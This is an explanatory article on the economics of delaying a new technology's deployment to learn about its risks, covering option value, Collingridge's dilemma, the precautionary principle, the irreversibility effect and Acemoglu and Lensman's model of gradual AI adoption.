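# Slowing the deployment of a new technology in order to learn about its catastrophic and misuse risks

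## What does it mean to hold a technology back in order to learn?

When a technology's dangers are not yet well understood, a government or the firm that owns the technology may slow its deployment in order to learn about them. It puts the technology into use later or in fewer places than it otherwise would, because it expects to know more about the possible harms before the rollout is complete. Deployment means putting a technology into real use, as distinct from developing or testing it. Adoption is the extent to which the economy or society then uses it. The reasoning for slowing deployment comes from economics and decision theory, and it applies to medicines, industrial chemicals, power stations and artificial intelligence. Unlike ordinary caution, it can favour delay even when a technology's expected benefits exceed its expected harms on present evidence.

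### The argument in four steps

1. The danger is uncertain. The technology may have a grave hazard, meaning a way in which it can cause serious harm, or it may have none.
2. Knowledge of the danger will improve.
3. Deployment is hard to undo.
4. So a slower start keeps open the choice to stop, should the news turn out bad.

Economists call the gain from keeping a choice open the option value of waiting. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models this argument mathematically. In the model, a technology is either good or bad for society, and at first nobody knows which. Wider use increases the gain if it is good and the loss if it is bad. Use can stay level or grow over time, but it can never fall. If the technology proves bad, a regulator who has held use down can keep it at that level, while one who has let it grow must accept a larger loss. However, holding use down also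 means forgoing benefits in the meantime, which is a pure loss if the technology proves good.

The conclusion depends on each of the first three steps. If everyone already understood the hazard, there would be nothing to wait for. If waiting could never reveal it, delay would only postpone the benefits. And if a government could withdraw the technology without difficulty and repair any harm it had done, it would be sensible to deploy at once and withdraw at the first sign of trouble. Irreversibility therefore means being unable to undo either the adoption of a technology or its harm after people recognise a hazard. For example, a manufacturer can pull a drug from pharmacies within days but have no way to cure the patients the drug has injured. The fourth step also assumes that whoever has the option to stop would use it.

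"Knowledge will improve" is a claim about probabilities, which buying a used car can illustrate. Suppose that 10 in every 100 cars of a certain model have a failing gearbox. For a buyer who knows nothing else, the probability that a given car has the fault is 10 percent, which is called the prior, the probability before new evidence. A mechanic detects the fault in 8 of the 10 bad cars and wrongly reports it in 9 of the 90 sound ones. The probability of a bad gearbox rises to 8 in 17, or about 47 percent, if the mechanic reports the fault, and falls to 2 in 83, or about 2.4 percent, if the report is clean. These are posteriors, the probabilities after the evidence.

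The probability averaged over both possible reports is still 10 percent, so a buyer can ask for an inspection without being pessimistic about the car. The inspection helps because the buyer can walk away after a bad report and buy the car after a clean one. The value of information is how much better a decision is expected to turn out because of evidence that arrives before it. That value is zero for a buyer who has already paid, or who would buy the car no matter what the mechanic found.

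### Other reasons for delay

People often want to slow a technology for reasons other than learning, and those reasons call for different policies. One is to allow time to build safeguards, such as a vaccine, a law or a technical fix. Safeguards reduce the danger itself, while learning only changes what people believe about it. Koh and Sanguanmoo keep the two apart in their model, then show how to add safeguards by letting a bad technology turn into a good one over time, at a rate that is the same or slower when the technology is already in wide use. One way to separate the motives is to ask whether the delay would still be worth having if nobody could build any safeguards during it.

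Plain risk aversion is also different from holding back in order to learn. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2003) illustrates it with a choice between a certain loss of $20 and a one percent chance of losing $1,980. Most people take the certain loss, even though the gamble costs slightly less on average ($19.80). Someone with that attitude would accept a sure loss to avoid a possible catastrophe even if no further evidence would ever arrive, whereas the learning argument also works for someone who cares only about averages.

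Holding a technology back in order to learn also differs from opposing it on moral grounds. People who are waiting to learn should be able to say what evidence would end the wait. Someone who believes that cloning a human being is wrong in itself will not change their mind on hearing that the procedure is safe, so for them a pause has no natural end.

### Where the knowledge comes from

Learning by waiting means that knowledge of a hazard grows over time, however widely the technology is used, because laboratory work continues and researchers can observe a product's first users for longer. Learning by use happens only when the technology is in use, and it is faster when use is wider. For example, a trial of 3,000 people will probably miss a side effect that affects one patient in 50,000, however carefully the doctors look.

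Koh and Sanguanmoo call the second process, learning from use, "learning by doing" and include scaling-up during development. Learning from use risks the irreversible spread of something dangerous, while learning by waiting means going without the benefits. The two also overlap, since some side effects appear only after many people have used a product and enough years have passed, and later evidence can change how scientists interpret signals they saw at a smaller scale.

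Much of the disagreement about speed is over whether society learns about a technology's risks mainly with time or mainly through use. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman model a society that learns about the risks of misuse over time, and find that gradual adoption is best. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), Gans assumes that people discover AI's harms by using it, and concludes that this generally favours faster adoption, especially if society can reverse it.

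It also matters whether the hazard is accident or misuse. An accident is harm that nobody intended, such as a reactor fire or a birth defect from a medicine. Misuse is the deliberate use of a technology to cause harm. Engineers can look for accidents by running the technology under stress and watching it, but the hazard from misuse depends partly on what other people will think of trying, and they may have reasons to hide it. A year with no known misuse may mean that the technology is hard to abuse, or that nobody capable has tried yet. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, places risks that depend heavily on how people respond to an innovation among those that societies have found hardest to manage.

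### Collingridge's dilemma and entrenchment

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described the problem that slow deployment is meant to ease. To avoid a technology's bad effects, people must know about them and be able to change the technology, and Collingridge argued that they usually lack either the knowledge or the ability. While a technology is young and easy to change, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are clear, in his words, "control has become costly and slow".

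*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the motor car. In 1908 manufacturers and governments could easily have changed the design of cars and the rules for their use, but they could not foresee smog or the problems with lead in petrol. Today they can measure those effects, but changing the system is very hard.

Collingridge called the cause of that difficulty entrenchment. Other technologies come to depend on the new one, so changing it means changing them too. Cars led to filling stations, and later to suburbs where daily life is barely possible without a car. Sunk costs, organisational routines and the need for many users to switch together add to the effect. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) discusses these causes under the related name of lock-in, and adds that small or chance events early on can set the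 path a technology takes.

Political pressure also favours deployment. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that the benefits of an innovation are usually foreseen, immediate and private, while its harms are unforeseen, delayed and spread across the public. By the time the harms become clear, the technology has organised defenders with money at stake, while the people it injures are scattered.

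*Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) draws out parts of Collingridge's work that later writers tend to skip. Competition between firms or states narrows the alternatives that anyone takes seriously. Large scale makes mistakes slow to correct, especially when a technology has long lead times and needs a lot of capital and special infrastructure. A society can also entrench a technology without deciding to, as in the "hedging circle" Collingridge described, where energy planners build extra capacity in case demand grows, consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, and demand grows as forecast.

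The record shows that technology can sometimes be controlled, contrary to a literal reading of Collingridge's dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that many new technologies do harm through familiar mechanisms. A new engine still burns fuel, for example, and chemists already know what exhaust gases do. Civil aviation and nuclear power are harder to analyse because their worst accidents are rare and have complicated causes, but a fairly small number of competent operators run them, and engineers can build in several layers of protection. Even in the easy cases, regulation tends to come late. Millions of dirty cars were on the road before anyone began to clean them up. The article counts this pattern as a success only if nature can absorb the harm in the meantime without sudden collapse or irreversible damage. So the case for going slowly is strongest where the mechanism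 of harm is unfamiliar and the damage would be permanent. It remains unclear how late is too late because, as *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (Liebert and Schmidt, 2010) notes, Collingridge was not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean.

Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, where people can discover a mistake quickly and fix it cheaply. He also rejected the kind of reasoning in the used-car example, because he thought nobody could attach useful probabilities to the effects of a young technology, which leaves no expected gain to maximise. The learning argument differs from his view on this point, and Croy gives good grounds for the difference. Flexibility costs money, and without some forecast of how severe and how frequent the mistakes will be, nobody can say how much flexibility is worth paying for. If ignorance were total, Croy argues,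 one might as well choose a path at random. But in most real cases some prediction is possible. The electric car of 1990, for example, was new in a sense, yet its consequences were far easier to forecast than those of the car of 1908.

### The precautionary principle

Law and diplomacy have mostly handled such cases through the precautionary principle, whose versions differ greatly. The weak version holds that uncertainty does not excuse inaction. The usual example is the Rio Declaration, which a United Nations conference adopted in 1992. Under it, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

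In its strong form, the precautionary principle allows no deployment without proof of safety. The Wingspread Declaration, from a 1998 meeting of scientists, officials and activists, adopts part of this by placing the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. How strict that burden is depends on what the proposer has to prove. In 2002 the president of Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, described a much stricter version to a US Senate subcommittee, under which an activity that poses an uncertain but significant risk must wait until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur.

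Sunstein accepts the weak form as a truism, useful against people who demand certainty before acting. He objects to the strong form because it forbids every course, including inaction, which also carries risks. A regulator who demands long testing protects patients from bad drugs but deprives others of good ones, a problem known as drug lag. Opponents of genetically modified crops may prevent ecological harm, or may keep cheaper and healthier food from people who need it.

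A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal instead. *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives an estimated 13,200 deaths in the United States in 2010 from respiratory illness due to coal-fired generation, compared with roughly 35 early deaths and 4,000 projected cancer deaths from the Chernobyl accident of 1986. Sunstein argues that the precautionary principle appeals to people because they notice the risk in front of them and overlook the risks that precaution creates.

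Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends the strong form and values its shift in the burden of proof because it requires firms to research the dangers of what they sell. This is an advantage, since somebody has to produce the knowledge and the firm is often best placed to do it. But shifting the burden does not by itself settle how to weigh the people who suffer while the research goes on.

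The argument for slowing down to learn does not depend on either form of the precautionary principle. The weak form rules out a bad excuse for doing nothing but gives no guidance on how long to wait. The strong form decides in favour of delay in advance, however much harm the delay does. The learning argument instead compares the expected outcomes of a fast start and a slow one, counting the harms of both. For a new drug, these include injuries to patients from a hasty launch and deaths among patients who needed the drug sooner. This comparison requires no proof of safety, and it can favour speed, for instance when no plausible finding would change the decision or when the lost benefits are very large.

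The question is pressing for artificial intelligence in 2026 because, as *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) observes, the rollout of generative AI has outpaced policy and many of its risks have become apparent only after wide deployment. Developers who publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot recall the copies. Koh and Sanguanmoo note that even the leading AI laboratories widely hold that society should buy time, at least to develop safeguards.

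## When is knowledge about a danger worth waiting for?

Buying time in order to learn is worthwhile only if people make a better decision at the end of it, and only if the improvement exceeds the benefits they gave up in the meantime. Decision theorists work this out by subtraction:

value of information = expected payoff when deciding after the evidence − expected payoff when deciding now

Both terms assume that the decision maker takes the best option available, and the first averages the results over all possible findings, weighting each by its probability. When the evidence takes time, the first term also excludes whatever the technology would have yielded during the wait. Health economists use a similar calculation to judge whether another clinical trial is worth its cost.

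### A two-period example

Suppose a technology yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, which might be years or decades, and has a 10 percent chance of being hazardous. If it is hazardous, anyone using it in the second period suffers a harm of 150, whether they adopted it early or late. Nobody can withdraw it after adoption. For simplicity, assume that benefits in the two periods count equally and that the government making the decision cares only about the average outcome.

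Adopting at once brings benefits of 20 and a 10 percent chance of a harm of 150, which is an expected harm of 15. The net value is 5, so an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits favours adoption. Suppose, though, that scientists will know for certain by the end of the first period whether the hazard exists. A government that waits for them gains nothing in the first period. In the second, there is a 90 percent chance that the technology is safe, in which case the government adopts it and gains 10. Waiting is therefore worth 9, and the value of information is 9 − 5 = 4.

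The delay removes most of the value of the scientists' answer. If they could answer today, the government would have a 90 percent chance of getting both periods of benefit. That chance is worth 18 on average, 13 more than adopting the technology without an answer. Waiting one period for the answer loses 9 of those 13.

The result also depends on how likely the hazard is. If its probability is p, adopting now is worth 20 − 150p and waiting is worth 10(1 − p). Waiting is better when p is above about 7 percent, but adopting now has a positive expected value until p reaches about 13 percent. Between those two figures, a cost-benefit test that ignores learning would approve adopting now even though waiting is better. Below 7 percent, the government should adopt now, even though waiting would reveal the hazard in time to avoid a catastrophe. At 5 percent, for example, adopting now is worth 12.5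 and waiting is worth 9.5.

The table changes one assumption at a time, with the probability back at 10 percent.

| Assumption | Adopt now | Wait one period |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption is irreversible and the evidence is perfect | 20 − 15 = 5 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| The evidence reveals only half of true hazards | 5 | 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 150 = 2 |
| The evidence has only an even chance of arriving in time | 5 | 0.5 × 9 = 4.5 |
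| The government ignores half of all warnings | 5 | 2 |
| The government can withdraw the technology in time to avoid all the harm | 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 19 | 9 |
| Withdrawal avoids only a third of the harm | 19 − 0.1 × 100 = 9 | 9 |

If the evidence misses half of true hazards, a clean result still lowers the probability of a hazard from 10 percent to just over 5, and the government would then adopt the technology. But waiting and then adopting after a clean result leaves a 1 in 20 chance of suffering the full harm, which is enough to make waiting worse than adopting at once. To be worth waiting for, the evidence must reveal at least 71 percent of true hazards. If it reveals fewer than about 36 percent, the expected harm exceeds the remaining benefit even after a clean result, so a government that had waited would refuse the technology whatever the scientists reported.

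Ignoring a warning does the same damage as missing a hazard, and the two failures compound. If scientists detect 80 percent of hazards and the government acts on 80 percent of their warnings, it stops only 64 percent of dangerous technologies, and adopting at once would have been better. A 50 percent chance that research produces no result does less damage, because a government without evidence in the second period would decline to adopt and so avoid the harm. False alarms also do fairly little damage in this example. If scientists caught every hazard, they could wrongly condemn up to 44 percent of safe technologies before waiting lost its advantage.

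Waiting makes sense only if evidence is likely to arrive in time, could change the decision, and will prompt someone to act. Adoption must also be hard to undo, because even a limited ability to withdraw the technology can remove the case for waiting. If scientists learn just as fast while the technology is in use, a recall that prevents only a third of the harm makes immediate adoption as good as waiting.

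### The irreversibility effect

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) formalized this reasoning for decisions about wild land. Once a developer floods a valley to make a reservoir, nobody can restore it, and people may later find that they valued the valley more than they had thought. Arrow and Fisher showed that the prospect of learning adds to the value of preserving the land, even for a planner who is indifferent to risk. Henry (1974), in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, independently reached the same conclusion and named it the irreversibility effect, the term still used.

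Economists call the added value quasi-option value. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) distinguishes it from the value of information for the decision as a whole. In the two-period example, the quasi-option value is 9, because a government that has waited expects 9 with evidence but gets 0 without it, since it would then not adopt. The value of information for the whole decision is only 4 (9 minus 5), because a government that expected no evidence would adopt at once and get 5.

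Arrow and Fisher's result assumes that people can learn by waiting, which Hanemann calls "independent learning" in *Quasi-Option Value* (1985). The result no longer follows if people can discover a hazard only by using the technology.

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, asked how far the irreversibility effect extends. In an all-or-nothing choice, the prospect of better evidence later can tip the decision towards holding back, but never away from it. This is because someone who holds back can respond to the evidence, and on average does at least as well with better evidence as with worse. The quality of the evidence makes no difference to the expected payoff of the irreversible option, since whoever has taken it can no longer respond.

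Most real choices are about how much to do. Better evidence spreads out the beliefs people might later hold but, as with the mechanic's report on the used car, leaves the average of those beliefs unchanged. Epstein's theorem concerns how the later benefit of holding back a little more today varies with what people come to believe. If that benefit is higher on average across widely spread beliefs than at the average belief (convex), the prospect of better evidence favours more restraint. If it is lower on average (concave), the prospect favours less restraint. If neither holds in general, whether better evidence favours more or less restraint depends on the particular evidence.

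Epstein illustrates the first case with a planner who can pave farmland for highways but cannot turn highways back into farms. Suppose that, on present knowledge, an acre will be worth 10 more as road than as farm next period. The planner would pave it then anyway, so leaving it unpaved today has no later value. Now suppose that a survey before then will show, with equal chances, that the acre is worth either 20 more as farm or 40 more as road, so the average is still 10 in favour of road. If the farm is worth more, the planner keeps it and gains 20 compared with having paved it. If the road is worth more, the planner paves the acre and is no worse off in that period than if it had been paved already. The survey therefore raises the later value of an unpaved acre from 0 to 10, which gives the planner a reason to pave less now. That value would have stayed at 0 if every possible result had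 favoured the road.

But Epstein also found a case in which the prospect of better information can make people save less, even though spending is irreversible. A person divides their wealth between consumption in three periods, and before the second decision they learn something about the return on investments. The effect depends on relative risk aversion, a measure of how much people dislike gambling with a given share of their wealth. People whose relative risk aversion is below 1 save more, and those above 1 save less. At exactly 1 it makes no difference. Better information lets people invest more wisely later, so they can expect to be better off, and some respond by spending more today.

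### Prudence and risk aversion

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, found the same tension in the use of a substance that may be toxic. In the two-period example, the harm was the same however long people had used the technology, but damage from asbestos or greenhouse gases grows with total exposure. In the paper's model, people consume the substance in two periods and suffer any damage in the second, in proportion to their total consumption minus the share of early consumption that has decayed. Between the periods, scientists refine their estimate of the toxicity. Gollier and colleagues compare two societies with the same current beliefs and ask whether the one that expects better science should consume less now.

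The prospect of better science affects current consumption in two opposing ways. Better science will let people adjust their later consumption to the true danger, so they can expect to be better off and have less reason to make sacrifices today. Gollier and colleagues call this the wealth effect. But better science also makes the future more variable as seen from today, because people will consume heavily after a reassuring report and sparingly after an alarming one. Many people respond to a riskier future by consuming less now so that they have more set aside, which is called the precautionary effect.

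The strength of the wealth effect depends on risk aversion, which reflects how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. The strength of the precautionary effect depends on prudence, the economist Miles Kimball's measure of how strongly people save against future risks. If v(c) is the utility of consuming c in the second period, absolute risk aversion is A = −v″/v′ and absolute prudence is P = −v‴/v″. Gollier and colleagues show that the prospect of better science justifies consuming less today only if prudence is at least twice risk aversion (P ≥ 2A).

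Being prudent is therefore not enough. Economists often assume that relative risk aversion, γ, is the same at every level of consumption. Then A = γ/c and P = (γ + 1)/c, so prudence exceeds twice risk aversion only when γ is below 1, the same dividing line as in Epstein's savings problem. Estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100, according to Gollier and colleagues, and explaining why shares have returned so much more than safe bonds would take a value of about 30. So nobody can assume that the condition holds. Even when it does, it guarantees more caution only in certain cases, such as when the risk is small, the damage can take only two values, or utility belongs to a mathematical family that includes the constant-γ form.

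Gollier and colleagues then add irreversibility by assuming that people cannot remove the toxic stock faster than it decays. People then have a further reason to consume less early on, because bad news may make them want a smaller stock than they can reach. In a numerical example, a scientific report moves the odds of high toxicity from even to either 70:30 or 30:70. When γ is 0.5, the prospect of that report lowers the best level of early consumption from 10 to 4, or to below 2 if the stock is irreversible. When γ is 1, the prospect of learning affects early consumption only if the stock is irreversible and the report is informative enough. When γ is 2, the effects of learning and irreversibility conflict, and making the report slightly more informative can lower or raise early consumption, depending on how informative it already was.

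These results compare a society that expects to learn with one that does not, so they do not justify heavy use of a dangerous substance. A society with a high γ may want to use very little of it whether or not better science is coming. The wealth and precautionary effects matter little when the stakes are small relative to total income, as with most single products, or when decision makers care only about average outcomes. In those cases, the irreversibility effect that Arrow, Fisher and Henry described remains. For a technology that could transform or ruin a whole economy, attitudes to risk matter a great deal, and they may weaken the case for waiting.

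### When caution is hard to undo

Another objection is that precautions can be irreversible too. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, gives the example of coal-burning power companies that have to install scrubbers, devices that clean exhaust gases. If the pollution turns out to be harmless, the companies cannot get their money back. This sunk cost is a reason to delay regulation, just as the risk of permanent damage is a reason to regulate early. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, describes the same choice between emitting less to avoid irreversible damage and investing less in pollution control that may prove wasteful.

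Climate economists found that the second consideration can outweigh the first. In one of Kolstad's models, a society that starts controlling its emissions cannot relax those controls later, and Gollier and colleagues note that this constraint makes early precaution the wrong policy. *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* (Ulph and Ulph, 1997) showed that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither of the conditions under which Epstein's theorem gives a definite answer. In some circumstances, as Gollier and colleagues report, the irreversibility effect in their model calls for higher emissions today.

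Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, gives an example in which waiting is only slightly better than acting now. A government can spend $2 billion to end the emissions of a pollutant, or wait ten years and decide then. The pollutant now does $20 of damage per ton each year, and in ten years the figure will be either $10 or $30, with equal probability. Acting now passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, with benefits of $2.5 billion, but waiting is better by $87 million. It saves an expected $1.33 billion in costs, because there is an even chance that the government will never need to spend the money, and adds $1.243 billion in expected damage.

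That answer assumes that 2 percent of the pollutant disappears each year. If only 1 percent does, the damage lasts longer, and acting now is better than waiting by $162 million. Greater uncertainty favors waiting. If the damage in ten years will be either $0 or $40 per ton, with the same average as before, waiting is better by $506 million at the original rate of decay. Pindyck explains this with a "good news principle": the government ends the emissions after bad news whether it waited or not, so the gain from waiting comes from the money it saves if the news is good. In his earlier paper, where the cost of damage drifts unpredictably from year to year, uncertainty can double the cost of damage needed to justify regulation, from $16 to $32 per ton.

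Pindyck's conclusion applies in reverse to the launch of a new technology, where the launch is the irreversible step. The gain from waiting comes from the harm that a government avoids if the news is bad, since it would adopt the technology anyway if the news were good. If the two-period example had a 1 percent chance of a harm of 1,500 instead of a 10 percent chance of 150, adopting now would still be worth 5, but waiting would be worth 9.9 instead of 9. If a harm of 15 were certain, there would be nothing to learn by waiting. Uncertainty by itself therefore favours postponing whichever step is harder to reverse, which can mean either speed or caution.

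This helps assess the argument that the benefits lost to delay are irreversible too. The death of a patient waiting for a drug is a permanent loss, and a comparison between acting and waiting must count it in full. The example does this by assigning no first-period benefit to a government that waits. But the death does not prevent the government from approving the drug later, so also counting it as a lost option would be double counting.

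Delay does take away a choice if it ends the technology permanently, for instance because investors leave, skilled teams break up or a temporary ban becomes politically impossible to lift. In the example, waiting is worth 9 only if the government can still adopt after good news. If there is a chance d that the delay ends the technology, waiting is worth 9(1 − d), which is better than adopting at once only if d is below 44 percent. Regulation can also limit later choices through its sunk costs. A rule that makes every firm rebuild its factories is expensive to reverse, whereas a cap on sales may cost little to lift.

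*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a later study of Epstein's theorem, concludes that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, though it fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another. As a general test, the effect holds if information becomes more valuable as people keep more flexibility. A regulator applying this test to a new technology would ask whether later evidence would be more useful to someone who had held the technology back and could still release it, or to someone who had released it and would have to withdraw it. Holding back has the advantage when copies, dependent users or lasting damage would make withdrawal ineffective, and when the restriction is easy to lift.

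Whether a restriction is temporary or permanent matters, as well as its timing. *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation*, which uses a model of the climate and the economy, suggests that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one. A temporary limit on a new technology has a similar advantage over a permanent ban, provided that the government would lift it after good news about the risks and extend it after bad news.

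## How fast should adoption go if dangers come to light with time?

The government in the two-period example had to adopt a technology everywhere or nowhere. A real economy can adopt it in some industries before others, so the question is how many industries should use it at each date. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman answer this question with a mathematical model in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. They had generative AI in mind, but the model applies to any technology that can spread through the whole economy and may turn out to allow grave misuse.

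### Two technologies and a possible disaster

Each sector of the model economy uses either an old, safe technology or a new one whose productivity grows faster. There is some probability of a disaster, meaning that the new technology will turn out to have many harmful uses. Acemoglu and Lensman mention mass unemployment, disinformation that harms democracy, and AI-aided cyberattacks that disrupt production.

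If the disaster strikes, every sector using the new technology at the time starts to suffer damage, and only some can go back to the old technology. Secondary schools might be unable to, since it may be impossible to remove chatbots from them even after it is clear that pupils are learning less. The damage is proportional to the new technology's productivity because misuse relies on the same abilities as productive use. For example, a system that writes better can also produce better disinformation.

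At the start nobody knows whether a disaster is coming. If one is, it strikes at random, at a constant yearly rate λ, however many sectors are using the technology. Each year without a disaster is therefore mildly good news. If m is the initial probability that a disaster is coming, the probability after t quiet years is

μ(t) = m e^(−λt) / (1 − m + m e^(−λt))

Suppose a technology has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous (m = 0.2), and a dangerous technology takes 20 years on average to cause a disaster (λ = 0.05 per year). Out of 100 such technologies, 20 are dangerous on average. After 20 years, about 12.6 of those 20 will have caused a disaster. Of the 87.4 technologies that have not, 7.4 are dangerous, or 8.4 percent. After 40 years, that share falls to 3.3 percent.

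Acemoglu and Lensman then work out what a planner would do who cared about the whole economy's output minus the damage. Until a disaster strikes, a sector can switch in either direction at no cost, so a year of use commits nobody to another year. The risk is of being caught using the technology when the disaster arrives. The planner can therefore take each sector and each moment separately, and should have a sector use the new technology when

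αQₙ − Qₒ > μλη × [ Qₒ/(ρ − gₒ) + (δ − α)Qₙ/(ρ − gₙ) ]

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the paper's example |
|---|---|---|
| Qₒ, Qₙ | Productivity of the old and the new technology | Equal at the start |
| gₒ, gₙ | Their yearly growth rates | 2% for the old; 2.6% or 3.8% for the new |
| α | How well the new technology suits the sector | 1 |
| δ | Damage after a disaster, per unit of Qₙ | From 1 to 5, spread evenly across sectors |
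| η | Chance that a sector using the new technology cannot switch back | 0.5 |
| λ | Yearly rate at which a coming disaster strikes | 0.05 |
| μ | Current probability that a disaster is coming | 0.2 at the start |
| ρ | Yearly rate at which the planner discounts the future | 0.04 |

The left side is what the sector gains at that moment by using the new technology. On the right, μλη is the chance per year that a disaster arrives and stops the sector from going back to the old technology. The bracket is the resulting loss, which is all the output the sector could have produced with the old technology plus all the damage in excess of the new technology's output. Dividing by ρ − g converts a stream that grows at rate g forever into a present value. At a discount rate of 4 percent, a stream that grows at 2 percent a year is worth 50 times its current yearly amount.

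The condition applies when damage is at least as large as output (δ ≥ α), which means any sector that can stop using the new technology after a disaster should do so.

### Forty years or sixty

The 2 percent in the example is the trend growth rate of rich economies, and the two rates for the new technology come from the lower part and the middle of a 2023 forecast of how much automation might add to American growth. Acemoglu and Lensman based the initial probability on a survey in which the median AI expert put existential risk at about 10 percent, and doubled that figure to allow for lesser misuses. The chance of being unable to switch back and the range of damages are assumptions.

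The paper reports that, with these values, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 percent a year and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8 percent. The adoption condition gives the path in more detail if no disaster has occurred.

| Quiet years | Probability that a disaster is still coming | Sectors that should have adopted, 2.6% growth | Sectors that should have adopted, 3.8% growth |
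|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.2% | 0% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1.2% | 100% | 100% |

With the slower growth rate, no sector should use the new technology for the first 18 years. Adoption then accelerates because expected damage is proportional to the probability of a disaster, so when that probability halves, the planner can accept roughly twice the damage. After 20 years without a disaster, only sectors whose damage would be less than 1.13 times their output should have adopted the technology. After 40 years, the limit is 4.1 times.

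Learning accounts for most of this adoption. If the yearly risk of a disaster stayed at its initial 1 percent whatever happened, only about 1 percent of sectors should have adopted the technology after 40 years, instead of 78 percent. The same evidence that justifies a slow start therefore also justifies faster adoption later, and a regulator who kept the early limits after decades of good news would be making a serious mistake.

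Whether adoption should speed up over time depends on sectors differing mainly in how much harm they could do. In their *Online Appendix* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman instead consider sectors that differ in how well the technology suits them. In that case, learning tends to make adoption slow down over time.

Part of the long delay also comes from assuming that the new technology starts out no better than the old. At 2.6 percent growth, it is only about 11 percent more productive than the old after 18 years, so waiting that long sacrifices little output. If it were 50 percent more productive from the first day, with everything else unchanged, about 12 percent of sectors should adopt it immediately and the rest within 29 years. Halving the initial probability of disaster to 10 percent would bring full adoption forward from about year 43 to year 32. The exact durations are therefore a poor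 guide to how long adoption of any actual technology should take, but a gradual rollout remains optimal in all these cases.

### Why faster growth can mean slower adoption

The most surprising result is that a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly after the first two decades. One example is a sector in the middle of the range, with damage of three times output. Let the old technology's output after 40 quiet years be 1. If the new technology has grown at 2.6 percent a year, using it brings an extra 0.27 a year against an expected loss of 0.19, so the sector should adopt it. If it has grown at 3.8 percent, the extra output is 1.05 but the expected loss is 1.72. The extra output is about four times as large as in the slower case, but the expected loss is about nine times as large, so the sector should wait, even though the new technology is now twice as productive as the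 old one. The sector should adopt in about year 48 with the faster growth, compared with year 35 with the slower growth.

When a technology grows faster, the loss from a disaster rises more than the gain from adoption, because the damage after a disaster keeps growing with the technology. At a discount rate of 4 percent, the present value of endless damage is 71 times its current yearly amount if the damage grows by 2.6 percent a year, and 500 times if it grows by 3.8 percent. Acemoglu and Lensman add that when a technology will make the distant future enormously rich, a few years' delay takes away only a small part of its total benefit. As the technology's growth rate approaches the discount rate, the best level of adoption falls to zero.

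In the early years the order is reversed, because the faster technology overtakes the old one sooner. The first sectors should therefore adopt it in about year 9 instead of year 18. The two adoption paths cross in about year 22.

This result needs damage that is both large and proportional to capability. The abstract of the 2023 working paper included only the second condition, and the published version added the first. Suppose a disaster would destroy only half of what the new technology produces in a sector. A sector that cannot switch back is then worse off only until the new technology is more than twice as productive as the old one, because the remaining half then exceeds the old technology's full output. At 3.8 percent growth that takes 39 years from the start, and at 2.6 percent it takes 116. Faster growth shortens this period, so it favours faster adoption. Some delay can still be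 right, and if the size of the damage is uncertain, any chance that it will be large lengthens the best delay, even if the average is small.

Acemoglu and Lensman also considered the case where damage stays constant as the technology improves. Faster growth then speeds up adoption, and adoption is much faster at both growth rates than in the main example. They defend their assumption of proportional damage by arguing that many of the conjectured dangers of generative AI grow with the models' abilities. That seems right for cyberattacks and disinformation, but it is less obvious for hazards like pupils' dependence on a chatbot, which may be about as bad with a mediocre chatbot as with an excellent one.

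A more serious weakness is that the result depends heavily on damage in the very distant future. With growth of 3.8 percent and a discount rate of 4 percent, half of the discounted damage falls more than 340 years after the disaster, whereas at 2.6 percent growth half falls within 50 years. The near-60-year path therefore assumes that the trapped sectors will neither escape nor find a remedy for centuries, and that their damage will keep growing. If they could repair the damage within a few decades, the larger multiple would mostly disappear, as would much of the reason to treat a fast-improving technology more cautiously than a slow one.

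### Why firms adopt too early

A firm's managers face the same choice as the planner, but they count only the damage that falls on the firm. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. Because the damage to firms is smaller than the damage to society, firms adopt sooner than they should.

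In the paper's illustration, the private damage is the square root of the social damage, so if a disaster in a sector would do harm worth 4 times output, a firm there bears harm worth 2 times output and others bear the rest. If the technology grew at 2.6 percent, firms would have adopted it in 92 percent of sectors after 30 years, when the best level is 29 percent. They would complete adoption in about year 30, when the best time is year 43. At 3.8 percent growth, they would complete it in about year 40 instead of year 59. The gap is widest in the most dangerous sectors because firms bear the smallest share of the harm there.

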